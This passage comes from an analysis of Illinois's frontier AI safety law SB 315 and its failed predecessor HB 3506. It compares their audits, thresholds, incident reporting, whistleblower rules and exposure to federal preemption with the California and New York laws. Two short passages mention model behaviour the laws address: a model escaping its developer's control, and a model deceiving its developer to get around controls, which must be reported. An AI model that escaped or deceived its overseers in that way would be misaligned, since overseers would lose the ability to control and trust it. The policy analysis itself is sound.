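The main dispute was over the annual audit. Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models and that the bill did not make clear what an audit would be based on. Wisor replied that specialist firms already evaluated AI systems and that traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG could also do the work. Didech answered that the companies supporting the bill had shown they were able and willing to comply. The Center Square reported all of these remarks in *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*.

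Kudon and Wisor can both be right, because firms can be capable of auditing a model before anyone has set a standard for accrediting them. But without a standard, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and a developer could choose the more lenient one. Didech's reply does not address this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been content with the audit because nobody had defined a strict one.

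Curran had made a similar point in committee on May 13, saying that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments the following week specified who could conduct an audit, what it had to include and how to protect proprietary information. Auditors must now demonstrate technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The changes satisfied Curran, who became a co-sponsor, but not TechNet, a trade group of technology executives. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on May 20 that auditors would still make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

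Kudon's argument about cost is weaker. He told Schweikert that audits would be an expensive burden on startups with few or no lawyers, but SB 315 requires audits only of large frontier developers. He answered that $500 million in revenue would soon be unremarkable in a fast-growing industry, and that small companies adapting powerful open-source models could count as frontier developers. The second point has some merit, because frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, but a startup in that position would not have to hire an auditor.

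Kudon also complained that Illinois had broken with the plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. That description is fair, but whether the break was a mistake depends on how much an annual check adds to a company's own account of its safety work.

### Was the bill too modest?

Experts have called SB 315 the toughest AI regulation in the nation, according to WTTW's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Legislation on AI Regulation, Insurance Rates* (2026). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill was a positive development but set a low baseline. He worried that its modest standards could get "locked in as the long-term norm."

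Wisor, who had helped shape the bill, pointed out at the signing that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework, so a company could keep its promises, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. He wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves and whether they were ready for release. HB 3506 had the same weakness. HB 4705's ban on deployments with unreasonable risk would have partly addressed it, though someone would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

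### Since the signing

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, most provisions of SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements come later. Those later requirements take effect on January 1, 2028, which early reports gave as the date for the law as a whole. The delay gives the auditing profession an extra year to develop the standards that Kudon and Linero found missing.

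The state has less time. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must set up a system for developers and the public to report incidents. It must also issue guidance and prepare annual reports, in consultation with the attorney general.

Litigation over state AI laws has so far centered on Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over that state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which covers the federal campaign against state AI laws, describes those suits but mentions none against Illinois. The Colorado case is still a warning that a state can weaken its law without having lost in court.

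### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and courts can find that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

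The Federal Trade Commission went further in July 2026 and proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. The commission's theory would be harder to apply to SB 315, because SB 315 deals with planning for disasters, whereas Colorado's original law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that make decisions about people.

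Congress is the more serious threat to the Illinois law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year preemption clause. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft would also have created federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

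The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks, which are the main subjects of SB 315. Because Pritzker had signed SB 315 into law 17 days earlier, its obligations might not count as "new," and lawyers would probably dispute this. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

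Industry groups have made an economic case for a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it doesn't show the cost of a law that applies to a handful of frontier developers.

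*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a separate Senate draft wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Illinois would lose its audits under such a law, but the federal government could block unsafe models, a power that neither HB 3506 nor SB 315 gave to a regulator.

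On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would replace its preemption clause with "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its annual audits if they were stricter than the federal version. Deciding which law was more protective could be difficult if a state required more frequent audits but Congress required more thorough ones. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after most of SB 315 takes effect, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

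## How does HB 3506 compare with the California, New York and Illinois laws?

HB 3506 would have applied in full to some companies that SB 315 mostly exempts, and it would have let the attorney general read unredacted audit reports. SB 315 is stricter about incident reporting and auditor independence. Unlike California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, neither prohibits releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

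### The other measures

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, include a way to shut down their models, and hire auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law grew out of a working group he convened after the veto. It relies mainly on disclosure, and a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, calls it "much narrower than its predecessor."

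The RAISE Act has two very different versions. New York's legislature passed the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 but negotiated a replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the June text and substituted one close to SB 53. The new text takes effect on January 1, 2027.

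Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is now Public Act 104-0538. It follows SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act in most respects, and adds a yearly audit. From January 1, 2027, developers must report on new models and safety incidents, and large frontier developers must also register with the state. The framework and audit duties begin a year later.

Some summaries mix up the two versions of New York's RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the law a 100-person threshold and a $100 million cost test, both from the repealed text. The table below uses the official texts and shows HB 3506 as the House committee amended it.

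| | HB 3506 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended 2026 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers using $100 million of training compute in 12 months, with one model at $5 million or more | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or of large modified versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, with a lower cost test for some derived models | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
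| **Harm threshold** | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Mass casualties," $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a protocol; report every 90 days | Protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework; report at release | Protocol and safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Framework, report at release, registration | Framework, report at release, registration |
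| **Audits** | Yearly | Yearly | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Incident reporting** | On terms the developer sets | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, and contractors working on critical risk | Employees, and contractors working on critical harm | Safety staff, alongside general whistleblower law | No provision | No provision | Safety staff, and any employee who reports a violation |
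| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation; large frontier developers only | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; large frontier developers only | $1 million, then $3 million; large frontier developers only |
| **Effect on liability** | Lists factors for negligence cases | State can seek damages; lists factors for reasonable care | Leaves other law in place | No private right to sue under the act | No private right to sue under the act | No private right to sue under the act |

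### Training cost, operations and revenue

Falling computing prices affect HB 3506's spending test and SB 315's test of computing operations differently. If prices halve, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a company could train a larger model before HB 3506 applied to it. SB 315's threshold is fixed at 10^26 operations, so more companies can afford to cross it each year, but its revenue test exempts the smaller ones from the framework and audit requirements.

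SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE generally covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At $75 million per 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.2 x 10^26 operations would cost $90 million, so neither bill would cover it. It would still be a frontier model under SB 53 and SB 315. HB 3506 would have covered its developer if the company had also spent $10 million on other foundation models that year.

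HB 3506 set no minimum number of computing operations, so it could also have covered a company that trained 20 models at $5 million each, even if none came near the frontier. The June version of RAISE dealt more directly with small but capable models. It covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a frontier model or its outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

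### A company with $300 million in revenue

Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue and no affiliates spends $150 million, at cloud prices, on one training run of 2 x 10^26 operations. It then releases the model in all three states.

Under HB 3506, the company would be a large developer because its spending exceeds both the $5 million and $100 million thresholds. It would have to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, report every 90 days and hire an auditor every year. The maximum civil penalty for violating those duties would be $1 million.

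SB 1047 would also have applied in full. Before it began training, the company would have needed a protocol and the ability to shut the model down. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost it up to $15 million, and a later one up to $45 million. Under the June version of RAISE, the company would have had to write a protocol, put safeguards in place and hold back the model if deploying it would create an unreasonable risk. It would not have needed an audit. Its first violation could have cost $10 million.

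SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 require much less of the company. It is a frontier developer under all three, but its revenue is $200 million below the threshold for a large frontier developer. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to mention catastrophic risk. The company must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect its safety staff if they report dangers. None of the three laws requires the company to write a framework or hire an auditor.

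Even these lighter duties are hard to enforce. The main penalty sections of all three laws name only large frontier developers, so the company could skip its release report without risking a fine under them. A state might find another legal way to enforce the duties.

If the company's revenue reached $520 million in 2028, it would become a large frontier developer in Illinois on January 1, 2029. It would need a framework immediately, and the audit requirement would begin 90 days later.

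HB 3506 deals better with companies that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. A company that can spend $150 million on one training run can afford an auditor, and low sales don't make its model safer. But the revenue test is easier to apply, because a company's accounts already show its revenue. HB 3506 would have required an estimate of what the company's computing would have cost on the cloud market.

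### Which disasters count

SB 315's casualty threshold is half that of HB 3506, but its definition of a catastrophic risk leaves out some serious cyberattacks. It includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." If a criminal group used a model to plan a billion-dollar attack but directed every step itself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. HB 3506 included any cyberattack that a foundation model carried out or assisted, provided the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

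SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have the same gap. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

SB 315 covers loss of control more broadly than HB 3506. It lists a model's escape from its developer or user as a separate way a catastrophe could happen, which the committee version of HB 3506 did not.

### Reports on a schedule or at release

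Under SB 315, a developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. HB 3506's explanations would have appeared one to four months after deployment.

HB 3506's regular reports would have given the public more information about models that companies had built but not released. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer instead sends the Illinois Emergency Management Agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

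The reports also differ in content. HB 3506 would have required a company to justify deploying a model that raised the level of risk. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps under the framework. A company could meet that requirement without explaining why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

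### A limit on releasing dangerous models

SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The June version of RAISE had a similar ban on deployment. Under either text, a company could have followed its own protocol and still broken the law.

Neither text said how much risk was unreasonable. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to issue yearly guidance on preventing such risks. A developer would still have had to decide before each release whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court might later have disagreed.

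HB 3506 fell between the two approaches. It had no ban, but the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene when a developer's activities presented an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. SB 315 has no such clause. It does prohibit large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. The agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file one.

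SB 1047 and HB 3506 both listed "relevant but not conclusive" factors for judging reasonable care. But SB 1047 created a duty of care that the state could enforce, while HB 3506 only gave courts guidance on a duty that already existed. SB 315 does not change that existing duty, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence case in Illinois.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but both laws define these incidents narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would have required a report as soon as a developer learned of a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which would have given officials time to act before anyone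 was hurt.

The newer laws require developers to report one kind of warning sign, a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 315's main whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The act also amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. It doesn't mention contractors, whom HB 3506 expressly included. SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error, because it exempts whistleblower reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

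### Three audit clauses

SB 1047 would have required the broadest audit. The auditor would have had to assess compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To do that, the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge how dangerous the model was.

HB 3506's audit was narrower than SB 315's, covering only the company's compliance with its own protocol and the rules on false statements and redactions. SB 315's audit covers everything in Section 10 of the act, including the framework, the release reports and the summaries for the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the act, but it does not cover incident reports or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections. SB 315's audit must determine whether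 a company has "substantially complied" and give details only of material deviations, whereas HB 3506's had to report "any instances of noncompliance."

SB 315 has much stronger rules on auditor independence than HB 3506, which required only a "reputable" auditor with suitable experts. Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The audit report must list the people involved, describe the auditor's method and disclose any conflicts of interest. SB 315 does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the same developer. It also gives no agency the task of settling such questions, whereas SB 1047 would have left them to a state agency with power to write binding audit rules.

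SB 315 gives the auditor access to unredacted material, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. These limits make sense for material that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. If a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would struggle to document its findings.

SB 315 gives state officials less access to the audit report than SB 1047 or the committee version of HB 3506 would have. Both of those would have let the attorney general see the full report on request. Under SB 315, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still provide it with redactions.

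The developer chooses what to redact from the audit report after the auditor has finished. It must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, but officials cannot compare the redacted report with the original unless they obtain the original some other way. SB 315's public records exemption covers unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one.

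### Did HB 3506 share text with the RAISE Act?

HB 3506 and RAISE as introduced share too much unusual wording for it to be a coincidence. Both bills refer to damage to "rights in money or property," and both exclude harm by "an intervening human actor" unless the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely." Neither phrase is in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The RAISE text used here is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as printed on March 27, 2025, before the changes that produced the June version.

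Leftover wording in the New York bill is more revealing. The bill used the terms "frontier model" and "critical harm," but its testing provision referred to another "foundation model" and to "critical risk," which it never defined. HB 3506 defined both terms. This suggests that the New York drafters worked from HB 3506 or from an earlier draft behind both bills. HB 3506 as introduced also had a leftover phrase, "covered models and covered model derivatives," from SB 1047.

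The Illinois and New York drafters may have copied from each other or had help from the same people, but the texts aren't enough to tell which. Didech filed HB 3506 on February 7, and a wiki page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gives March 5 as the date of RAISE's introduction. HB 3506 gained the term "large developer" and the combination of $5 million and $100 million tests only in a March 18 amendment, so Illinois could have taken them from New York. The same amendment required testing to consider a model running with "increased computational resources," a phrase that was missing from New York's March 27 text but appeared in the version that passed in June.

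The 2026 amendment replaced most of this shared language in New York law with text very close to SB 53. For example, the new findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits to New Yorkers, as California's do for Californians.

SB 315's audit clause resembles the one in RAISE as introduced, including the 90-day grace period for companies that newly qualify. New York had dropped that audit by June 2025. SB 315's requirement on auditors' expertise is closer to HB 3506, which required an auditor to employ or contract people with "technical expertise in the safety of foundation models." SB 315 requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting people with the same expertise in frontier models. Neither SB 1047's audit clause nor New York's has a similar phrase. The wording could have come from HB 3506, from Didech's later HB 4705, or from someone who advised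 on several of these bills.
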